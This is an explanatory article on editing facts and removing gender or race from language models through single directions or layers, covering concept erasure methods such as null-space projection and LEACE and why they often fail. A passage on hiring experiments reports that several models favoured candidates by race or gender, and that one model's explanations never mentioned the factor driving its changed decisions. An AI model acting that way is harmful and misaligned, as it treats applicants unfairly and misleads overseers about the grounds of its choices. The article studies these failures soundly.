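# Editing facts and reducing bias in language models through a single direction or layer, and why it can fail

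## Edits to one direction or one layer, and what they assume

A language model learns the mistakes and prejudices in its training text. It may name the wrong capital for a country, or assume that nurses are women and engineers are men. Retraining the model to correct one such answer is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to find the part of the model that carries the fact or bias and change only that part.

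Some edits change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, by shifting them along a fixed direction that represents a concept such as gender. Others change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, in one or a few layers. Whether either kind of edit can work depends on how the model's parts store and use information.

### How a transformer arrives at its next word

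Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token: a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer $l$ on one token as two additions:

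$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and FFN is the output of its feed-forward network. The heads and the network each add their output to the token's existing vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of that sum there.

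*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it, and that different layers can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces of the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band with room for millions of channels that barely disturb one another. Much of the hope for small repairs rests on the assumption that changing one channel should leave the others as they were.

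An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each token so far, takes the weighted sum of their activations, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the current token's stream. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", a head at "of" can put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and copy the information that earlier layers stored there.

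A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, using two weight matrices. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the better the activation matches that pattern, the more strongly one neuron fires. The strength of the firing scales one row of the second matrix, and the layer adds the scaled rows to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common comparison to a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added row is the value. This comparison helps explain why people looking for stored facts started with feed-forward layers.

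After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by one more matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, so apart from a rescaling step, each word's score is the sum of one contribution from the starting vector, one from each attention head and one from each feed-forward layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can also influence any later one through the stream, even many layers away. A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out a given task.

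### A concept as a direction

Shifting activations along a direction to change a concept makes sense only if the model represents that concept as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and said that he had quickly moved from asking whether it was true to asking what it meant. People meant at least three things by it. The oldest meaning, from work on word vectors, is that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a probe, a simple linear classifier, can predict the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output and nothing else.

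Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tied these senses together with counterfactual pairs, that is, pairs of words that differ in one concept only. For male⇒female the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). The model gives the text so far a vector $\lambda(x)$ and every possible next word $y$ a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the score of $y$ is their inner product. A concept $W$ has a linear representation among the word vectors if a single vector $\bar\gamma_W$ exists such that for every pair

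$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The length $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair. The direction may not.

From this definition they prove that $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a probe. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to $\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W$. For steering, they use a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, in the space of texts. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word has a capital letter. The two vectors coincide only under a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and training does not determine which rule to use. This is a practical problem for editing because removing a direction means keeping only what is perpendicular to it, and what counts as perpendicular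 depends on the rule.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model. For every concept except thing⇒part, the paired words differed along a shared direction far more consistently than random pairs did. As they added more of the male⇒female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the top prediction for the next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

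In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence for the hypothesis. The strong form, that all features a network uses lie along directions, has counterexamples (transformers place the days of the week on a circle). The weak form, that some features do, has many supporting examples but is very hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is well defined only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%. They also note that the proofs, including Park's, cover only the last layer, but researchers tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective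 steering in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

Reading a concept from an activation also doesn't show that the model uses it, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found a related gap mathematically, between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with its own vector $a_i$ multiplied by the feature's strength. A probe for feature $i$ is a vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $a_i$ is about 1 and with every other $a_j$ about 0. The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ need not point the same way. Removing the direction $b_i$ from the activation therefore defeats that probe, but leaves any part of $a_i$ outside that direction, which some other component could still read.

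### What each kind of edit takes for granted

Activation edits usually use a unit vector $v$. They either add a multiple of it to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, or remove the component of $h$ along $v$, giving $h - (h\cdot v)v$. Removal is the simplest form of concept erasure, which aims to make a concept unreadable from the activations. Removing a single direction assumes that the concept is one-dimensional.

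Weight editing replaces a matrix $W$ in a chosen layer with $W + \Delta$. Knowledge editing aims to change the model's answer for one fact without changing its other answers. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The Colosseum / is in the country of / Italy", and the edit replaces the object, for instance with "Spain". Locate-then-edit methods first search for where the model stores the fact, for instance by causal tracing, and then rewrite the weights there, for instance with a rank-one update. These methods assume that the information is localized, meaning that one component carries it, rather than distributed over several components, possibly with copies.

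People who use either kind of edit also tend to assume that if the model's answer has changed, its knowledge has changed too. If the model used to answer "Italy" and now answers "Spain", they conclude that the old fact is gone.

Each of these three assumptions can hold without the others, though people often treat them as one. Suppose that five components in five different layers each add 1 along the gender direction $v$. A probe will find gender along $v$ in every layer from the first of those onwards, so the concept is one-dimensional in each of them. But it is also distributed, because deleting any one component leaves 4 of the 5 units. If $v$ is removed from the activation just after the third component, the last two add 2 units back. Conversely, a single feed-forward layer could write the day of the week onto its circle, and the information would then be localized in that layer even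 though no single direction captures it.

A concept may need a different direction for each grammatical role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that a plain sum of concept vectors is the same for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. They propose that models store pairs of a filler and a role, such as "chef" as the object of a sentence. Swapping one filler for another then shifts the activation by a fixed vector that depends on the role. On simple sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", their construction accounted for over 60% of the variation in the language models' activations and over 90% in models built to represent whole sentences. If they are right, an editor who has found the direction for a word as subject still needs to find another for the same word as object.

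### An old answer with two supports

An edit can target the component that contributes most to an answer and still fail to change it. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of" and only two components affect the choice between "Italy" and "Spain". A feed-forward layer adds 3 to the score of "Italy", a later attention head adds 2, and "Spain" gets 0. A softmax over these two words gives "Italy" a probability of 99.3%. Any sensible search would pick the feed-forward layer to edit, because its contribution is larger. But deleting that contribution still leaves "Italy" 2 points ahead, with a probability of 88%.

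A stronger edit rewrites the feed-forward layer so that it adds its 3 to "Spain" instead. "Spain" now scores 3 and "Italy" scores 2, which gives "Spain" a probability of 73%. But the attention head still adds 2 to "Italy", so if a reworded prompt triggers the rewritten layer more weakly and it adds only 1 to "Spain", the model answers "Italy" again.

Real models add up their answers in roughly this way. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, recalls facts, and found four mechanisms that all raise the score of the correct answer. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, "Rome" as well as "Italy". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many country names, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many answers of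 the requested type. Most of these mechanisms could not have produced the right answer alone. Subject heads contribute even when the question is about something else. Given a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raised the score of "basketball".

The calculation leaves out interactions between components. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) deletes a component by setting its output to zero before it enters the residual stream, which also removes the component's effect on every later layer. If the attention head in the example copies what the feed-forward layer wrote, deleting that layer removes the head's 2 as well as the layer's 3. In *The Hydra Effect*, however, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted one attention layer and saw another compensate. If the head compensated in the same way, its 2 might grow.

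*Look Before You Leap* (2026) directly tests whether the effects of deletions in feed-forward and attention layers add up. It reports deletions across spans of neighbouring layers and compares the effect on factual words with the effect on function words such as "the". The gap was 9.85 for feed-forward layers, 7.06 for attention and 9.82 for both at once. If the effects added up, the last figure would have been near 17. The gap is larger for feed-forward layers here, but the figure for attention is too large to ignore.

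In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give more direct evidence on where facts sit. They used 2,000 prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. First they looked for the earliest layer after which the model needs no further work on the name. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Next they replaced the activations going into some of the earlier layers with those for a different person, such as Bill Gates, to see which layers the model could do without and still answer "German". The models could skip some layers, but they hardly ever managed with only one. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial lookup of the token vectors.

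Hochman and colleagues then continued the search into deeper layers. In 80.1% of LLaMA's cases and 82.7% of Qwen's, they found another set of layers that also led to the right answer, usually a longer and deeper one. An edit that blocks the usual route may therefore leave a second one open. The percentages are a lower bound, because the search was greedy and probably missed further routes. Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the models ever use the deeper routes without intervention. If the models never do, those routes matter less for editing than the percentages suggest.

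Models also differ in how widely they spread information. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take both pictures and text, focusing on the attention heads that favour what the model remembers over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, deleting a group of 21 heads changed the answer in many examples, and in 85.5% of those, deleting any single head would not have been enough. In PaliGemma 3B the corresponding figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. An edit to one head might therefore work well in PaliGemma but achieve very little in Qwen-VL.

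### How researchers score an edit

Knowledge editing has three standard measures. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new object on the prompt used for the edit, such as completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Spain". Generalization is whether it also does so on rewordings, such as "The country where the Colosseum stands is". Specificity is whether unrelated answers stay the same, so that the model still places the Pantheon in Italy. There is a tradeoff between generalization and specificity, because a rewritten layer that responds only to the exact wording of the edit will fail on rewordings, while one that responds to anything Roman will also make the model place the Pantheon in Spain. Work on bias needs similar checks of whether the measured bias falls, whether it also falls on a test not used to design the method, and how the model's other abilities change.

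All of these measures are based on the model's output. Efficacy in particular often depends only on which of two words has the higher score. In that case, a lead of 1 for "Spain" counts as much as a lead of 5, even though a lead of 1 in the example above disappeared when the wording changed.

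## Removing gender from word and sentence representations

Work on removing a concept by deleting its direction began with gender in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way in every sentence, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. No later layers can restore the concept after an edit, so if deleting a direction fails, either it was the wrong direction or one direction was not enough.

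### A gender direction in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). But a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave one component much larger than the rest, and they used it as the gender direction $g$. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" lay furthest towards "he".

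Their edit has two steps. For every word $x$ that ought to be neutral, the first step subtracts the component along $g$ and rescales the result to length 1:

$$x \;\to\; \frac{x - (x\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert x - (x\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

The second step gives paired words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector except for their components along $g$, which it makes equal and opposite. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component.

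To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. The share of analogies in which at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype fell from 19% before the edit to 6% after it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". The edit preserved pairs that depend on biology, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. Performance on standard benchmarks barely changed. Two word-similarity scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score for solving analogies stayed at 57.0.

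Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied "indirect bias", which links neutral words to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After the edit, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of a scale from "softball" to "football", although "bookkeeper" was. They had no ground truth for how much indirect bias there should be, so they gave this example without measuring the effect across the vocabulary.

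### Neutral words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made that measurement in *Lipstick on a Pig*. The edit places "nurse" at the same distance from "he" and "she", but it hardly moves "nurse" relative to "receptionist" or "caregiver", so words that were close before the edit stay close. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average absolute component of 327 occupation words along $g$ was only 0.08. Removing components of that size from two words changes their inner product by only $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$. Even if two words have components of 0.3 each and a similarity of 0.6, the edit leaves them with a similarity of $(0.6 - 0.09)/0.91 = 0.56$.

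Gonen and Goldberg first took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother", and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before the edit and 92.5% after it. Gonen and Goldberg then trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias correctly for 98.25% of the test words before the edit and 88.88% after it.

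They also counted the male-associated words among each profession's nearest neighbours. This count correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.747 before the edit and 0.606 after it. Typical male names also remained closer to career words, and typical female names to family words.

Another method, from Zhao and colleagues, did no better. They trained word vectors from scratch to put most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which they could then drop. Clustering still recovered the old bias for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was right 96.53% of the time.

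These tests label each word by its original vector's component along the direction from "she" to "he", so they measure how well the rest of the vector predicts the component that the edit deleted. The predictions are very accurate. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They worry less about analogies than about uses such as sorting job applications, where a system could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using "he" or "she".

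### Removing one classifier after another

If a classifier can still predict gender after one direction is removed, one response is to remove the direction that classifier uses and try again. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this repeatedly, in a method called iterative null-space projection. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the component along the classifier's weight vector $w$ from every word vector. This leaves the word vectors in the classifier's null space, the set of vectors whose dot product with $w$ is zero. The next round trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors. The aim is to make the vectors linearly guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than by always guessing the more common label.

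Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, with 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the differences of ten hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender in word vectors takes up "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

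The method did much better than the earlier edit on some of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The overlap between clusters and gender dropped from 100%, a perfect match, to 0.31%. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Surprisingly, the curved-boundary classifier from *Lipstick on a Pig* did no better than chance on the same vectors, so whether gender appears to have been removed depends on the classifier used.

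Ravfogel and colleagues then moved from words to whole texts, using 393,423 short web biographies of people in 28 professions. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession from a vector produced by BERT, a 2018 Google language model. The researchers measured bias as the difference between men and women in the true positive rate, which for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier identifies as surgeons. After they removed the directions of 300 gender classifiers from the vectors, the typical gap across professions (a root mean square) fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

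Removing a concept can lower accuracy far more when the concept is correlated with the task. In another of their tests, a classifier judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and the researchers varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. When the share was 50%, removing the dialect information lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When it was 80%, removing the information reduced the gap between the two groups of writers from 0.45 to 0.15, but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

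### Why a classifier's direction is the wrong one to remove

The same method was less effective inside a transformer. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, a researcher trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from halfway up the model. It was right 95% of the time. After the researcher removed the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the text GPT-2 wrote barely changed. It took more than five removals to have a noticeable effect. However, removing a single direction found by another method, at an angle of about 53 degrees to the first, brought a new classifier down to about 50%. This weakened the initial interpretation that GPT-2 spreads gender over many dimensions.

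For example, suppose two equally large classes of points in the plane have means $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The difference in means is $(2,2)$. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its difference in means divided by its variance, because a noisier coordinate is less reliable. This gives $(2, \tfrac12)$, which points along $(4,1)$.

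To remove this direction, take the unit vector $u = (4,1)/\sqrt{17}$ and replace every point $x$ with $x - (x\cdot u)\,u$. The difference in means changes in the same way:

$$(2,2) - \frac{(2,2)\cdot(4,1)}{17}\,(4,1) \;=\; (2,2) - \tfrac{10}{17}(4,1) \;=\; \left(-\tfrac{6}{17},\ \tfrac{24}{17}\right).$$

The classes still have different means, so a new classifier can tell them apart. If the points follow normal distributions, the best accuracy drops from 86.8% to 64.5%, still well above 50%. A second round of iterative null-space projection would remove the only direction left and reduce every point to zero. Removing the difference in means instead, with $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, takes $(2,2)$ to $(0,0)$. The best accuracy is then 50%, and the points still vary along the other direction.

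The classifier's direction works well for reading the class because it gives little weight to the noisy second coordinate. But the classes differ just as much in that coordinate as in the first, so removing the classifier's direction leaves most of the difference in the second coordinate in place. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng described this distinction between the vector used to read a feature and the vector that represents it.

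Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that in linear regression the direction that best predicts gender generally differs from the direction to remove. Let the rows of $X$ be the word vectors and let $y$ hold their gender labels as numbers. The best predictor uses the direction $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, whereas the direction to remove is $X^\top y$, the covariance between vectors and labels. The iterative method can therefore delete more dimensions than it needs to. They have no such formula for classification, so they train a classifier and a projection against each other, the first to lower the prediction error and the second to raise it. The single effective direction in GPT-2 was found with this method.

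Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, gave a geometric explanation. The iterative method mostly used support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. That gap depends on the points at the edges of the classes and hardly at all on the many points inside them. They suggest subtracting one class's mean from the other's and removing the resulting direction once. When they repeated the GloVe experiments, this single removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level the iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach.

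The single removal also did less damage. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while 35 rounds of the iterative method changed 43. For 22 first names, the iterative method replaced 56 of 66 neighbours, mostly with tokens that are not ordinary names.

The extra rounds seemed to raise the correlation between word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and to lower scores on tests of gender stereotypes. To check whether these gains had anything to do with gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the mean difference once and then 34 random directions. The correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and the stereotype scores were similar to those of the iterative method. The later rounds therefore probably helped by reducing the number of dimensions rather than by removing more gender information.

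### A closed form, and the theorem behind it

*LEACE* (2023) identifies the smallest edit to a representation $x$ that prevents linear predictors from recovering a concept such as gender. Its main theorem concerns linear predictors, which give each class a score of the form $b + Wx$, and convex losses, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimizes. No linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Equivalently, every coordinate of $x$ has zero covariance with the class label.

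One half of the proof shows that if all the class means are equal, no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. A linear predictor's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so equal means give equal average scores. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality), so a constant guess with those same scores does at least as well. The other half shows the converse for cross-entropy. If the constant guess is optimal, no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to each weight must be zero. This condition forces the class means to be equal.

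Many edits make the means equal. The one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance, is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\bigl(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr), \qquad W = \bigl(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\bigr)^{+}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the mean of all the vectors and $\Sigma_{XX}$ is their covariance matrix. The matrix $W$, which earlier stood for a predictor's weights, is now a fixed transformation that whitens the data by stretching and rotating them until they have the same variance in every direction. The matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the vectors and the labels $Z$, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which contains the directions in which the whitened data vary with the labels. The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula isolates the part of $x$ that correlates with the label and subtracts it.

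In the example with the two classes in the plane, the overall mean is zero and the formula comes down to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{4x_1 + x_2}{5}\,(1,1).$$

The edit subtracts a multiple of $(1,1)$, the direction of the difference in means, from each point, and the classifier's direction $(4,1)$ determines how much. This moves both class means, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, to zero. The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary perpendicular projection that removes $(1,1)$. The change can be smaller because making the means equal only requires sending $(1,1)$ to zero, so the edited points can lie in a subspace that isn't perpendicular to it. Earlier work had assumed that the perpendicular projection must be best because it moves each point to the nearest point of the perpendicular subspace.

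*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE never removes more than one direction in the whitened space for a concept with two classes. Two groups of points always have a single line through their means, whatever produced the points, so linear algebra guarantees that one removal defeats linear classifiers. That result is therefore no evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, under which the model itself would represent gender as a direction. The 35 rounds of the iterative method are equally poor evidence for dozens of gender directions, because each round removed the wrong direction.

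After LEACE was applied to BERT's biography vectors, a linear classifier could predict gender from them no better than chance. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, a smaller drop than with the iterative method in the 2020 experiment.

The choice of removal method can change which BERT layer seems to rely most on parts of speech. In one test, researchers removed information about 18 word classes, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and the damage was greatest at layer 11. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the word classes, and the damage was greatest at layer 6.

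*LEACE* also describes how to erase a concept from every layer of a transformer. Fitting the edits separately on the unedited model may fail, since a change in one layer alters the activations in all later ones. The procedure therefore works through the layers in order, fitting each edit after applying the earlier ones. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by frequency alone. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should do better, so the edits probably damaged other information too.

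### What equal means leave open

Suppose one class has half its points at $-1$ and half at $1$, while the other has half at $-3$ and half at $3$. Both means are zero, so by the theorem the classes are linearly guarded, and logistic regression would do no better than ignoring the input. But a classifier that checks whether a point is more than 2 away from zero separates them perfectly.

A linear classifier can still be right 75% of the time here, by cutting at 2 and assigning the points at 3 to the second class and everything else to the first. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. The points at $-3$ lie far on the wrong side of the cut, and a convex loss penalizes them so heavily that the classifier has a higher loss than a constant guess.

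Outliers can cause the same problem. Suppose all points of one class sit at 0, while three quarters of the other class sit at $-1$ and the remaining quarter at 3. The means are again equal, but a cut at $-0.5$ classifies 87.5% of points correctly. If we draw one point from each class, the second class's point is lower 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal, as measured by AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one class above another. Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed this weakness in their own method and proposed replacing the means with a kind of median for many dimensions. This guarantees a minimum number of errors for any linear classifier, but the median is too slow to compute exactly for 300-dimensional vectors.

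A non-linear classifier can still recover gender from real word vectors after a linear edit. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the mean difference from GloVe, a small neural network recovered gender 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% after 35 rounds of the iterative method. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to prevent this by training neural networks instead of linear classifiers. In each round, it moves every vector along the network's gradient at that point, towards the surface where the network assigns both genders equal probability. But protection against one kind of non-linear classifier may not extend to another. *LEACE* cites earlier work with kernel methods, in which an edit fitted to one kernel did not generalize well to others. It conjectures that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in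 detail how the data were generated.

Equal means across a whole dataset also don't guarantee equal means within each part of it. Gender might be unreadable over all biographies but still readable among nurses, if the difference there cancels out an opposite one among surgeons. This may explain why, in the LEACE experiment, the gap between men and women went back up from 0.084 to 0.158, about two thirds of the way to where it had started, when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020 and trained each round's gender classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession, which protects only the groups that someone has labeled.

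The GPT-2 experiment also shows that a model can still favor the matching pronoun when a linear classifier can no longer detect gender in the edited layer. The researcher scored this preference from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.87 before any edit and 0.82 after removing the ordinary classifier's direction. Removing the more effective direction, which had left a linear classifier at chance, lowered the score only to 0.73. Flipping the sign of the activation's component along that direction, instead of deleting it, lowered the score to $-0.29$, meaning that the model tended to pick the wrong pronoun.

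A likely reason is that the deleted component was one clue among several, as in the Colosseum example. A name earlier in the text still points to "he", and reversing the component can outweigh that clue, while deleting it cannot. The edit also changed how GPT-2 continued some prompts unrelated to gender, so part of the effect may be general damage. Debiasing a whole language model therefore requires testing the text it produces as well as its activations.

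## Removing race, gender and stereotypes from a language model's answers

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Deleting a gender direction in the middle of GPT-2 had little effect on the pronouns it produced, but a similar edit has worked much better on newer models that screen job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real resumes for IT jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the name and pronouns, so the same qualifications appeared under the name Tamika Williams in one prompt and Todd Baker in another. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates, or between women and men.

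Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate in every prompt. With a short prompt this seemed to be enough, and the racial gap in four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. But when they added the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, the gap rose to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps consistently favored Black and female candidates. Asking for reasons didn't expose the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the name changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models kept favoring women for jobs in Japan even after the prompt told them to disregard name and gender.

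Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models' activations. To find the directions, they used an existing synthetic dataset of short descriptions of people facing decisions about jobs, credit and the like. At each layer they averaged the activations over all tokens for each of two groups, such as Black and White, which gave two mean vectors $r_+$ and $r_-$. They subtracted one from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to a unit vector $u$. The edit changes every activation $v$ to

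$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u).$$

$b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. If those averages are 8 and 6, the edit sets the component to 7 for everyone. Ordinary deletion would set it to 0, a value the model may never have produced for any applicant. In early trials, deletion worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

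Another advantage of moving everyone to the midpoint is that it doesn't require knowing which group the model favors, which can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models and found that OpenAI's models favored White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, while the 2026 model had no measurable gap.

The edit is linear, but it acts at every token and in every layer rather than in one place. If only one layer is edited, later layers can add the information back. Editing after every layer removes the information each time a layer adds it, so Karvonen and Marks did not need to find where the model stores race or gender.

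After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college alumni group. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, with Georgetown and Emory. The table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the share of candidates the model would interview when the prompt included the company details.

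| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. This is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest gap they report in their summary is 12 points. Raising the less favored group to the level of the other would then add 6 points to the overall rate, or 12 if done for both race and gender. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. With the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

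The edit can also make interview rates fair without hiding race completely, if the remaining information about race rarely changes a decision. Dividing by the standard deviations usually makes $u$ point in a different direction from the difference in means, so the group means can still differ after the edit. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear classifier could then still detect race.

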